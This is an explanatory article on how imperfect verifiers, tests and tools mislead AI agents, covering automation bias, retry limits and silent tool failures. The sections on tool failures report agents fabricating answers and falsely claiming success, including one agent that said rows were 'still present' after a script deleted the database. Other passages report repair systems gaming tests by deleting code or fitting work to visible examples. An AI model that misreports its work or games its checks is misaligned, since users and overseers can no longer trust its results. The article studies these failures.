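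An agent *overreacts* if its belief moves further from its starting point than Bayes' rule allows. In the worked example, a pass should raise the agent's probability that a result is right from 30 to 68 per cent, but an agent that takes the pass as proof raises it to 100 per cent. The opponent can exploit this by offering a single act, such as shipping for a gain of 1 if the result is right and a loss of 4 if it is wrong. An agent that updates correctly declines after either verdict, but the overreacting agent accepts after a pass and loses an average of 0.26 per task. It still accepts if the opponent scales up both amounts, so its average loss has no upper limit. Multiplying both by a thousand, for example, raises the loss to 260 per task.

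An *underreacting* agent moves its belief in the right direction but not far enough. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that an agent that underreacts to every possible signal does at least as well, on average, as it would by declining every offer. Suppose such an agent wrongly ships work that the verifier has refused, because its belief that the work is good has fallen only from 30 to 20 per cent. If shipping looks worthwhile at 20 per cent, it must be worthwhile at 30 per cent, so shipping everything would be worthwhile on average. The agent's gains after passes therefore outweigh its losses after refusals.

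Few agents face an opponent who designs their tasks to exploit them, so the unlimited loss is a worst case. Agents can also lose by trusting a check too little. With a false pass rate of 5 per cent, a pass in the worked example is right about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that treated it as only 75 per cent reliable would hold everything back and give up the available gain of 0.16 per task. Not every mistake in updating makes information harmful. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) notes that mistaken beliefs can leave an agent worse off than if it had learned nothing, but also cites work on many updating rules under which some information is never worse than none.

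An agent can overreact even if it knows the verifier's error rates exactly. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer point out that when there are two possible states and two possible signals, starting from the wrong probability always causes an overreaction to one of the signals. Suppose an agent using the verifier from the example is as overconfident as the GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers, and expects 73 per cent of its work to be right when only 35 per cent is. After a pass, it would calculate a 93 per cent chance that its work was right, when the true chance would be about 73 per cent. With a loss of 4 for each error, it would ship the work and lose an average of 0.17 per task.

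Good's proof also doesn't cover an agent that rewrites its code until the tests pass, or picks the plan a simulator scores highest, because the verdicts influence which results the agent ends up with. The share of its passes that are wrong may then be much higher than the share measured on single attempts.

### When people stop looking

A team that introduces a test suite may keep its human reviewer, who may then read less carefully. In the worked example, suppose the reviewer sees only the results that pass the verifier, still accepts 10 per cent of the wrong ones, and makes mistakes unrelated to the verifier's. The two checks together are worth 0.24 per task, compared with 0.02 for the reviewer alone. If the reviewer becomes less careful, the combination remains better than the reviewer alone until the reviewer accepts more than half of the wrong results that the verifier has passed.

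Psychologists have measured this loss of attention in simulated cockpits. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who monitored a flight with and without a computer's help. Skitka's report *Automation*, written for NASA, describes an experiment with the same design and matching figures. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. For half the students, a computer aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but said the gauges and map were always accurate.

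The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. On six, it stayed silent when the students needed to act. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41 per cent, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 per cent. On the remaining six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, or 65 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same percentages for the published paper. In her discussion, Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on the six silent events as 65 per cent, but the figure calculated from her averages is 59 per cent.

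Over all 100 events, people with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68, according to Skitka's report. The abstract of the 1999 paper states the opposite, which is true of the six silent events. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on the events where the aid was right and lost about 6 on the twelve where it was wrong. If each error on those twelve events had been twice as serious as an error elsewhere, the aid would have done more harm than good. As with the verifier in the worked example, whether the aid was worse than nothing depends on how serious the errors it causes are.

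On average, the students thought the aid announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. So their mistakes look more like a failure to check the gauges than a result of overestimating the aid. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, both by missing events and by following wrong instructions.

In a second experiment, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a second person made no measurable difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. Telling students that they must check the aid didn't reliably help either. Only training that explained the two typical errors helped. It reduced the number of wrong instructions students followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed as many events as before.

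Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which the warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire they could check. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

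People can also underuse a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants decided whether a signal was present with help from a fairly accurate computer. They did much worse than they could have by combining its advice efficiently with their own judgement, and pairs of people worked together more efficiently than a person and the computer did. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* summarises earlier findings that an aid more reliable than the person improves the joint result. People depend on the aid less as its reliability falls, but below about 75 per cent reliability they may keep using it even when they would do better to ignore it.

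Most of Skitka's participants were students taking part for course credit, and the joystick task needed constant attention. A programmer reading a patch has more time and different reasons to be careful. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) found that research on automation bias in modern workplaces that use AI was still limited, so the cockpit figures can only suggest how large the effect might be for code review.

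Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 3 per cent of wrong patches, but misses 41 per cent of the wrong patches that have already passed the tests. If the tests accepted more than about 7 per cent of wrong patches, adding them would let more errors through than using the reviewer alone. The crash check on security repairs accepted far more than that.

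## What happens when an agent retries or rewrites until a test passes?

When an agent's work fails a test, the agent can start from scratch, which researchers call *resampling*, or try to repair the work. Either way, it keeps producing new versions until one passes. Each version is another chance to get the task right, but also another chance for a wrong result to pass. A test that sometimes passes wrong results can therefore do much more harm when an agent has fifty attempts than when it has one.

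### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose an agent makes independent attempts at a task and hands in the first one that passes. As before, p is the share of attempts that are right, t the true pass rate and f the false pass rate. Each attempt has a probability pt of being right and passing, and a probability (1 − p)f of being wrong and passing. Otherwise the verifier refuses it, and the agent starts again in the same position as before. The chance that an accepted result is right is therefore the same on the hundredth attempt as on the first:

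pt / [pt + (1 − p)f],

or p / [p + (1 − p)f] if the verifier accepts every right result.

The agent in the earlier example is right 30 per cent of the time, and its verifier accepts all its right results and 20 per cent of its wrong ones. With one attempt per task, it submits a right result on 30 per cent of tasks and a wrong one on 14 per cent. With up to five attempts, it submits right results on 64 per cent and wrong ones on 30 per cent, so both rates more than double. With no limit, the rates are 68 and 32 per cent, so retrying cannot raise the agent's success rate above 68 per cent.

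Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the formula for any number of attempts. If a = pt is the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that it passes at all, then the probability of handing in a right result within n attempts is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)<sup>n</sup>].

Extra attempts don't reduce the number of right results. They do harm only if submitting a wrong result is worse than submitting nothing.

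If the false pass rate is zero, the ceiling is 100 per cent. Stroebl and colleagues point out that false rejections then matter little, because the agent can keep trying until a right result passes. But when the verifier also passes some wrong results, each rejection of a right result leads to another attempt, in which a wrong result may pass. If the verifier in the example rejected half of the right results, the ceiling would fall from 68 to 52 per cent.

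False rejections do the most damage when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied an open-source programming agent on 492 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a language model to estimate the probability that each patch was correct. With one attempt per task and no verifier, the agent solved 32.5 per cent. Submitting only patches rated above 50 per cent reduced this to 25.1 per cent, because the verifier rejected some correct patches and the agent had no other attempt to submit. The best policy was no verifier with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

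### Measurements on programming exercises

Stroebl and colleagues wanted to know whether a weak model with many attempts could match a strong model with one. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. For Cohere's Command Light, they collected 1,000 per HumanEval task so that fewer tasks would have no passing program. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites as the hidden tests. They dropped tasks where the original tests rejected programs that the larger suite accepted, so they studied false passes without false rejections.

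Models that did worse on their first attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. This relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so these models could not match GPT-4o however many attempts they made. Tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks analyzed, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

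Next, the researchers gave a correct program a reward of 1, a wrong one a fixed penalty, and a failure to find any passing program 0. Attempts themselves carried no penalty. For two Llama 3.1 and two Code Llama models, they shuffled each task's 200 programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for every limit on the number of attempts. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. With a large enough penalty, the best limit was zero, meaning that the agent should not attempt the task.

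The share of passing programs that were wrong rose sharply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B. It rose more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so more attempts were worthwhile with them when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also found that the wrong programs that passed were harder to read than correct ones. These programs less often followed instructions to use a naming style, limit line length or comment the code.

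All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and nobody appears to have recomputed the cost curves for models from 2025 or 2026. Iyengar's HumanEval and MBPP analysis reuses Stroebl and colleagues' programs, so it isn't an independent check. The limit of five attempts has therefore been shown only for old models on easy exercises. The ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it applies to any model whose verifier sometimes passes wrong answers.

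Iyengar also reports a result that seems to contradict Stroebl and colleagues. Across 17 models on HumanEval, stronger models had higher false pass rates, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but the two papers measure different quantities. Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, which rises as models get stronger, while Stroebl and colleagues measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which falls. Suppose a weak model is right 10 times in 100 and a strong one 85 times, with the false pass rates just given. The tests accept one or two of the weak model's 90 wrong programs, and these make up about 12 per cent of its passes. The strong model's mistakes are harder to catch, so the tests accept four or five of its 15 wrong programs, but these make up only about 5 per cent of its passes.

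When a verifier accepts more wrong answers from a larger model, a developer can compensate by adjusting the passing threshold if the verifier gives scores, but a test suite has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar looked at 19 reward models, which are trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them accepted more wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90 per cent of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger one, about what chance would produce.

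### Why later attempts do worse

Tasks vary in difficulty, and an agent usually doesn't know in advance which ones are hard. If every task were equally hard, the tenth attempt would be worth as much as the first, and the agent would have no reason to stop after five.

Suppose half the tasks are easy, with a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt, and half are hard, with a 1 per cent chance. The verifier accepts all right results and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A right result scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1.

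| Limit on attempts | Tasks solved correctly | Wrong results handed in | Wrong share of passes | Average reward per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 13% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 47.0% | 11.3% | 19% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 29% | 0.30 |
| 20 | 53.6% | 31.8% | 37% | 0.22 |
| None | 56.0% | 44.0% | 44% | 0.12 |

In its first few attempts, the agent mostly passes easy tasks, and 95 per cent of those passes are right. After four attempts, only 5 per cent of the easy tasks have yet to pass, compared with 78 per cent of the hard ones. Each further attempt at a hard task has a 1 per cent chance of a right pass and a 5 per cent chance of a wrong one, so about five in six passes on hard tasks are wrong. By 20 attempts, these wrong passes have cancelled out everything the agent gained by retrying.

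A refusal is therefore evidence about the task as well as the attempt. The chance that a task is hard starts at 50 per cent and rises to 94 per cent after four refusals, when a fifth attempt loses more than it gains on average. An agent that could identify the hard tasks at the start would skip them and retry only the easy ones.

Stroebl and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They classed 58 per cent of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87 per cent, and the rest as hard, with a success rate of 13 per cent. The verifier accepted 25 per cent of wrong programs. With these figures, the best limit is two attempts if an error does as much harm as a success does good, and one attempt if it does twice as much harm.

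Competition mathematics has a similar mix of easy and hard problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved problems from the MATH benchmark on an average of 27 per cent of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, the model would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten attempts. The real figure was 61 per cent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

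Adding a second model helps less than expected because different models tend to fail on the same problems. On 38 of the 128 problems, both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B succeeded in fewer than 5 per cent of attempts. Sharing the attempts between them raised success by 1.6 percentage points. In Iyengar's simulation, the gain would have been about 5 points if their failures had been independent.

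### Repairing work after a failed test

An agent that repairs its work can learn from the error message, so its second attempt may be much better than its first. But a false pass ends the repair while the program is still wrong, and a false rejection makes the agent try to fix a program that already works, which may break it.

Both can happen in the method from *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 wrote a program and up to six tests for it. If the program failed any of them, the model wrote a short explanation of what had gone wrong and used it to rewrite the program. The process stopped when all the tests passed or the attempts ran out. The benchmark's own tests then decided whether the final program was right.

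| Benchmark | GPT-4, single attempt | Reflexion | Wrong programs among those that passed GPT-4's tests | Right programs among those that failed them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% | 1% | 40% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% | 16% | 59% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hard problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% | 13% | 37% |
| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% | 16% | 51% |

On the Python version of MBPP, the method did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues attribute this to false passes. Of the programs that passed GPT-4's tests, 16.3 per cent were wrong, compared with 1.4 per cent on HumanEval. But false passes alone can't explain the result. If the first program is wrong and the tests accept it, the agent submits the same program it would have submitted without tests, so it does no worse. The method can do worse than a single attempt only if the agent replaces a correct program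 with a wrong one, and it rewrites a correct program only when the tests wrongly reject it.

The last column of the table supports this explanation. On the Python version of MBPP, 59 per cent of the programs that failed GPT-4's tests were correct and needed no repair. If a repair broke one of them, the tests could then wrongly pass the broken version. The Rust version of MBPP had the same proportion of false passes, yet the method gained 4.5 points there. GPT-4's first attempts were wrong more often in Rust, so more programs needed repair and there were fewer correct ones to break. Part of the three-point loss in Python may also be due to chance.

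Shinn and colleagues prefer false rejections to false passes, because the agent may recognise that a test is wrong and leave the program alone. Even people find it difficult to recognise a faulty test. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that the researchers found 28 faults in their own benchmark's verifiers, including 24 false rejections and 2 false passes. They had first blamed the model in all but one case.

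A later study, *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025), tried to make repair safer when the tests are unreliable. A useful test needs an input that exposes the bug and the correct output for that input. Models often failed to supply both. When Qwen2.5 7B wrote tests without seeing the faulty program, 26 per cent of the inputs exposed a bug and 57 per cent of the expected outputs were right. When it was shown the program and asked for a test that would break it, 40 per cent of the inputs exposed a bug, but only 41 per cent of the outputs were right. The inputs most likely to reveal a mistake are often unusual cases, for which the right answer is also harder to work out. With either method, only about one test in seven met both requirements. Training the model to write tests raised this to one in five.

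The UTDebug repair procedure adds two safeguards. To reduce wrong expected outputs, the model works out the answer for each input eight times, and UTDebug keeps the test only if more than half of the answers agree. To limit damage from bad edits, UTDebug generates several tests, uses one to guide the repair, and keeps the new program only if it passes more of the whole set than the old one did.

With Qwen2.5 7B and the tests from the trained model, the full procedure repaired 37.5 per cent of 325 faulty MBPP programs. Removing only the option of going back lowered the rate to 34.4 per cent, and removing only the majority vote over repeated answers lowered it to 26.2 per cent. Wrong expected outputs therefore did more harm than edits that suited only one test. However, a majority vote cannot remove systematic errors, such as a misunderstanding of the task that the model repeats in every answer.

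Imperfect tests were usually better than none. Prasad and colleagues compared four models on three sets of faulty programs, and in 11 of these 12 comparisons the models did worst when they debugged without tests. The exception was Qwen2.5 32B, the strongest of the four, on 170 programs with subtle bugs. It repaired 32.9 per cent of them by criticising its own code, but only 22.9 per cent using tests it had written without seeing the faulty program. Only a quarter of those tests had inputs that exposed the bug, so the repair process may have stopped early on many programs that were still faulty. The repair rate rose to 40.6 per cent when the same model aimed its tests at the particular program, and to 45.3 per cent with tests from a specially trained version of the model.

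Every program in that experiment started out faulty, so the agent could not break a working one. The loss from poor tests came from missed repairs, whereas Reflexion's loss on MBPP came at least partly from breaking correct programs.

### When the tests share the program's mistakes

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that several strong models often write their own tests while working on SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that misunderstands a task may make the same mistake in both the program and the tests. Suppose a task asks for the whole numbers "between 1 and 5", and the user wants both ends included. A model that leaves out the ends will write a program that returns 2, 3 and 4, and a test that expects 2, 3 and 4. The wrong program passes this test and a correct one written on another attempt would fail it, so more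 attempts make the wrong result more certain.

In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced such misunderstandings on purpose. They added a false sentence to the description of a programming task, for example that a list was sorted, and left the hidden tests unchanged. A model wrote 64 programs for each task and a set of tests to choose among them. In one task, a program had to decide whether swapping numbers between two lists could make every number in the first list even. The chosen program found the first even number in the second list and treated all the numbers after it as even. None of the model's tests had odd and even numbers in the mixed order that would have exposed this mistake, although the 64 programs included a more robust one.

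The effect is easiest to see for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on MBPP. The 64 programs included a correct one on 78.7 per cent of the tasks, with or without the false sentence. The model's tests led to a correct choice on 74.7 per cent of the tasks without the false sentence and 68.7 per cent with it. This six-point loss came entirely from worse choices among the programs.

To see whether the tests were responsible, the researchers kept the programs written under the false sentence but removed the sentence from the instructions for writing tests. The tests then missed fewer of the correct programs. In another experiment with a smaller Qwen model on HumanEval+, extra tests from the same model raised the success rate by only one percentage point, and extra programs lowered it slightly. A separate reviewer, told to look for fragile code without relying on the false sentence, raised the success rate by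 nearly five points.

The models were relatively old and small, and the researchers planted the mistakes. The experiment therefore shows what happens after an agent misunderstands its task, but not how often agents do so.

Tests can also miss a mistake because they are incomplete. In *TestSuiteBench* (2026), agents built on six recent frontier models wrote test suites from a description of a program, and the researchers ran each suite on versions of the program with planted bugs. The best agent's tests caught 55 per cent of the bugs, and four of the six agents caught fewer than 40 per cent. The agents seemed to understand the descriptions. On average, 88 per cent of their tests were valid, meaning that a correct program passed them. When the agents wrote the programs themselves, their programs passed up to 93 per cent of the reference tests. The suites were often too small and lacked the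 combinations of inputs that would have exposed a bug. An agent that stopped as soon as such a suite passed would leave many bugs in place.

Using several language models as judges may not solve the problem, because the same answers may fool several of them. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight judging models on 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. A third of these answers fooled at least six of the judges. Replacing a single verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51 to 53 per cent and the share of right answers accepted from 93 to 96 per cent. The success rate hardly changed. Extra verdicts helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, because the judges made different mistakes. The majority accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single judge, and the success rate rose by between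 1.2 and 4.8 percentage points, depending on the number of attempts.

### An older example from automatic program repair

Programs that repair other programs had these problems long before language models were used to repair code. GenProg, a well-known early system, changed faulty code until a version passed all the tests. In 2015, Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches reported for GenProg and two similar systems. They found that the overwhelming majority were wrong and most amounted to deleting part of the program.

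Deleting code can make a test suite pass because the suite usually checks only some of what a program should do. If a feature causes a crash in one test and no other test uses that feature, removing it makes the whole suite pass. The user loses the feature, and if the deleted code was a safety check, the patch may also introduce a security vulnerability. Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that could only remove functionality, to show how little existing systems achieved beyond deletion. Kali produced at least as many correct patches as those systems.

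*Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) gave two automatic repair systems one set of tests to work with and judged their patches with another. When a program already passed most of its tests, the systems were as likely to break working behaviour as to fix the fault. Patches were better when the tests used for the repair covered more of the program. Novice programmers also fitted their code too closely to the tests they could see, and the automatic systems did no worse than the novices.

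These systems had no task description, so we can infer little about modern agents from their error rates. But current agents can make the same kind of mistake. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which programming agents build other agents to a client's requirements, the builders often fitted their work to the visible examples, and the agents they built rarely met the requirements on new cases.

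### When test results do help

Agents should still use test results. On the 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 solved 60 per cent with a single attempt. When Shinn and colleagues let it reflect on its work and rewrite it without running any tests, it solved only 52 per cent, because it could not tell when a program was already right and made harmful changes. With both tests and reflection, it solved 68 per cent. The sample is small, and each of these two results differs from the single-attempt result by only four problems.

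*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers on systems that improve their own work or help to develop AI. It reports that almost all new systems for revising answers rely on an outside signal, such as the result of running code, and that papers on self-correction without one have become rare. The gains from revision depended heavily on the quality of that signal.

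*ExecCritic* (2026) gives a direct comparison on recent models. Qwen-3.5-35B repaired bugs from SWE-bench Verified with feedback from three different sources of tests:

| Tests used for feedback | Bugs repaired by Qwen-3.5-35B |
|---|---|
| None | 61.2% |
| Written by Qwen | 57.3% |
| Written by GPT-5.6 | 65.3% |
| Reference tests | 69.4% |

The same model did the repairs throughout, so whether feedback helped or harmed depended on the tests. Qwen's own tests were the less reliable of the two generated sets when the researchers checked them separately against the original and the correctly repaired code.

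GPT-5.6 did benefit from its own tests on SWE-bench Verified, where they raised its success rate from 81.5 to 85.7 per cent. On SWE-bench Pro they made almost no difference: the rate was 62.3 per cent with them and 61.6 per cent without. The reference tests raised the rate to 89.7 per cent on Verified and 73.4 per cent on Pro.

The gains from the reference tests probably overstate what sound tests would achieve in ordinary work. In SWE-bench, tests of this kind also decide whether a repair counts as successful, so an agent that receives feedback from them is working directly to raise its score. OpenAI found that the tests in many SWE-bench Pro tasks require details that the task description leaves out, and feedback from such tests can reveal those details to the agent. Some of the 11.8-point gain on that benchmark may therefore come from learning what the tests require rather than from writing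 better code.

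## What does an agent do when a tool falsely reports success?

When a tool fails silently, the agent has no error message or failed test to respond to, so the mistake can affect everything it does afterwards.

### From half a table to a wrong total

In a simple case from *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026), an agent has to report the total of a set of revenue figures. It asks a tool for the rows, and the tool returns half of them with a success status. The agent adds up those rows and reports "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total is $48,750.

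The agent correctly adds the rows it has seen, but its claim that the total covers all the rows is false. The tool's reply gave no sign that any were missing, so someone who checked the agent's log would find a successful read followed by a correct sum.

A timeout or an access denial leaves the agent in a better position than a false success report, because the error message shows that something went wrong. The agent can then try again, look for the data elsewhere or tell the user that it couldn't get it, though it may still handle the error badly.

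Agents can also pass a wrong value on to other tools. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with many tools to choose from, agents that received a plausible value from a failed tool used it in a later call in 42 per cent of cases. They never did this with an explicit error message, partly because an error message is seldom usable as a value.

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early study of the problem, gave five language models 300 short arithmetic problems, each with a calculator result that had a wrong digit, too many or too few digits, or the wrong sign. The models often copied the result and invented a justification for it. Their accuracy was as much as 47 per cent lower than they could achieve without a calculator.

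When the models only had to accept or reject the calculator's result, the larger ones caught most of the errors, including some on problems they could not solve themselves. All the models caught errors more often on problems they could solve. Whether they rejected a result depended more on how many of its characters differed from the right answer than on the size of the numerical error.

These models are now old, and a tool's errors are unusually easy to catch in arithmetic because a model can redo a sum to check it. An agent that asks a database how many records match a description usually has no other way to know the answer.

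### Silent faults in real tools

Public databases often give wrong replies that look normal. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 15 public services that scientists use by sending them requests containing plausible mistakes. Eleven of them answered at least one such request with a success status and a wrong result. ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, ignored a misnamed filter and reported 2,921,148 records, when the correct count was 4,225. Of the 14 services that could be tested for missing records, six returned fewer than requested without reporting an error. The revenue example has the same fault, although an agent that knew how many records to expect could notice the shortfall.

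Eleven of the 15 services have such a weakness, but that figure doesn't measure how often requests go wrong. Agents built on seven open-weight models answered 92 per cent of questions correctly when they had accurate documentation for nine of the services. The researchers then changed one filter name in the documentation, so that the agents would send a filter that the service ignored. The agents then gave a wrong count 90 per cent of the time. Three versions of GPT-5.6 did so 58 per cent of the time.

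Dip and colleagues also built a catalogue of 400 records that returned only a count. Its faults included ignoring a filter and reporting at most five matches. The open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74 per cent of the runs with a fault, and the three GPT-5.6 models did so in 59 to 89 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of the three, although it answered nearly every question correctly when the catalogue worked. A model that uses its tools reliably will also repeat their errors if nothing in the reply looks wrong.

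Command-line programs can fail silently too. Many ask a question before they act, such as whether the user wants to delete a file. If the software that runs the agent has closed the program's input, the program can't receive an answer. It then takes its default action, which may be to do nothing, and may still return 0, the code for success. In *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 156 commands that ask questions, with the input closed. Eighteen (11.5 per cent) returned 0 without doing what they were supposed to do. For example, `docker system prune`, which should delete unused data, removed nothing. The figure for all commands would be much lower, because the researchers chose only commands that ask questions.

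A program's default when it gets no answer can also be dangerous. In one run, a database migration script asked for confirmation, received no answer, deleted the database and returned 0, the code for success. The agent reported that the rows "are still present". Across 225 runs on 15 tasks in which a question blocked the requested action, agents falsely claimed success 34 times with the input closed. They did so 9 times when the software kept the input open and told them that the program was waiting for an answer. The five models were older ones from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, but any model would have lacked the same information.

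### How often agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) ran 1,920 trials to measure how often agents notice a fault. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a travel-booking service and a trading platform. In most trials, a program interfered with one tool call by making it time out, removing the tool, rejecting the call as if a parameter had been renamed, or returning a wrong value in the expected format. A wrong value might be a number altered by 20 to 60 per cent or a list with an item missing. The remaining trials had no added fault.

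A language model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the tool's reply as a problem. The model was not told which fault had occurred. It agreed with a human coder on 86 per cent of 92 trials. The analysis leaves out 226 trials in which the planned fault never occurred.

| What happened to the tool call | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Environment ended in the expected state |
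|---|---|---|
| No added fault | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Tool removed | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reacted to 91.3 per cent of the faults that came with an error message, compared with 58.8 per cent of the wrong values. Timing does not explain the gap, because the timeouts and the wrong values typically occurred at the same point in the task.

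The 26.8 per cent in the first row is the rate at which agents objected to tool calls that had succeeded. Some of the agents that objected to a wrong value would therefore have objected to a right one too. If we treat the agent as a verifier of its tools' replies, it accepted about 73 per cent of right values and 41 per cent of wrong ones. The difference between those rates, Youden's J, is 0.32, compared with 0.65 for faults with an error message.

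An agent can notice a wrong value only by comparing it with something else it knows. It might see that a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity, or that an item has vanished from a list since the last call. Some of the altered values may not have conflicted with anything the agent knew, in which case more care would not have exposed them.

The last column of the table captures the harm from wrong values only when it changes the final state of the environment. The fault altered only the tool's reply and left the environment as a successful call would have. An agent that read a wrong fuel level and passed it on to the user would still count as having recovered, unless it also acted on the value in a way that changed the environment. By this measure, wrong values seem to have done little harm. Their figure of 60.4 per cent is within the normal variation between runs, since even without a fault,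 two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3 per cent of the time.

*When Tools Fail* (2026) reports that recovery was 37 per cent lower after silent faults than after explicit errors. Some faults in that benchmark recur on every call, so the agent must realise it needs a different tool. Kraishan's faults occurred once and the tools then worked normally, so an agent that noticed nothing could often continue without further trouble.

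Agents also did no better overall when they noticed a fault. Those that treated the reply as a problem reached the expected state in 55.6 per cent of trials, compared with 55.7 per cent for those that did not. This comparison combines different types of fault, some of which are easier to notice or to recover from than others. When Kraishan compared trials with the same type of fault, agents that noticed it did somewhat better, but the advantage was no longer statistically clear after allowing for differences between models.

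### What the user is told

Kaynar and colleagues graded the agent's final answer, so their results better reflect the harm a user would suffer. Four agents worked on 30 tasks with real files, small databases and a local web server. The researchers introduced nine types of fault and made sure every task had another route to the right answer. They classified each outcome as correct, an honest failure (the agent said it could not get the data, or gave no result) or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact).

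In 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agents were right 45.6 per cent of the time and fabricated an answer 17.3 per cent of the time. The fabrication rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated answers more than three times as often.

Agents fabricated answers in 38.3 per cent of runs with truncated data, as in the revenue example, and in no more than 17 per cent of runs with any other fault. Even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated answers in 27 per cent of its runs with truncated data. When the operating system denied access to a file, the agents seldom found the right answer, but they failed honestly in 78 per cent of runs.

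The 38.3 per cent figure is probably an underestimate of the danger of truncated data, because in nearly a third of those runs the agent never made the relevant call, or the call returned something that the fault could not shorten, such as a single row. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, but the difference is modest. The type of fault accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in fabrication and the model for about 4 per cent, so neither is much help in predicting how a particular run will end.

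A separate experiment gives better evidence that the content of the tool's reply is what misleads agents. The researchers interfered with the same call in the same tasks and varied only the reply.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data, as if complete | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

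The share of honest failures was almost the same in all three cases. Telling agents that the data were unavailable reduced fabrication mainly because more of them then found the right answer another way. An agent with partial data has no reason to look for another way. The difference was large for DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated 25 per cent of its answers with partial data and none after the message, but small for Llama-3.1-8B, which fabricated 37 and 33 per cent. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), which tested agents in 16 domains, also found that fabrication depended mainly on whether the tool signalled its failure.

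The results suggest that agents invent answers more often when they accept bad data at once than after repeated attempts have failed. Among runs with a lasting fault, agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7 per cent of cases, compared with 21 per cent for those that retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying protects an agent, because truncated data produce no visible failure and all of those runs therefore fall into the group with few retries. Better evidence is that agents given truncated or garbled data repeated the call no more than once in 91 per cent of runs. Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the data on first sight and builds its answer on them.

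### Prompts, warnings and a second model

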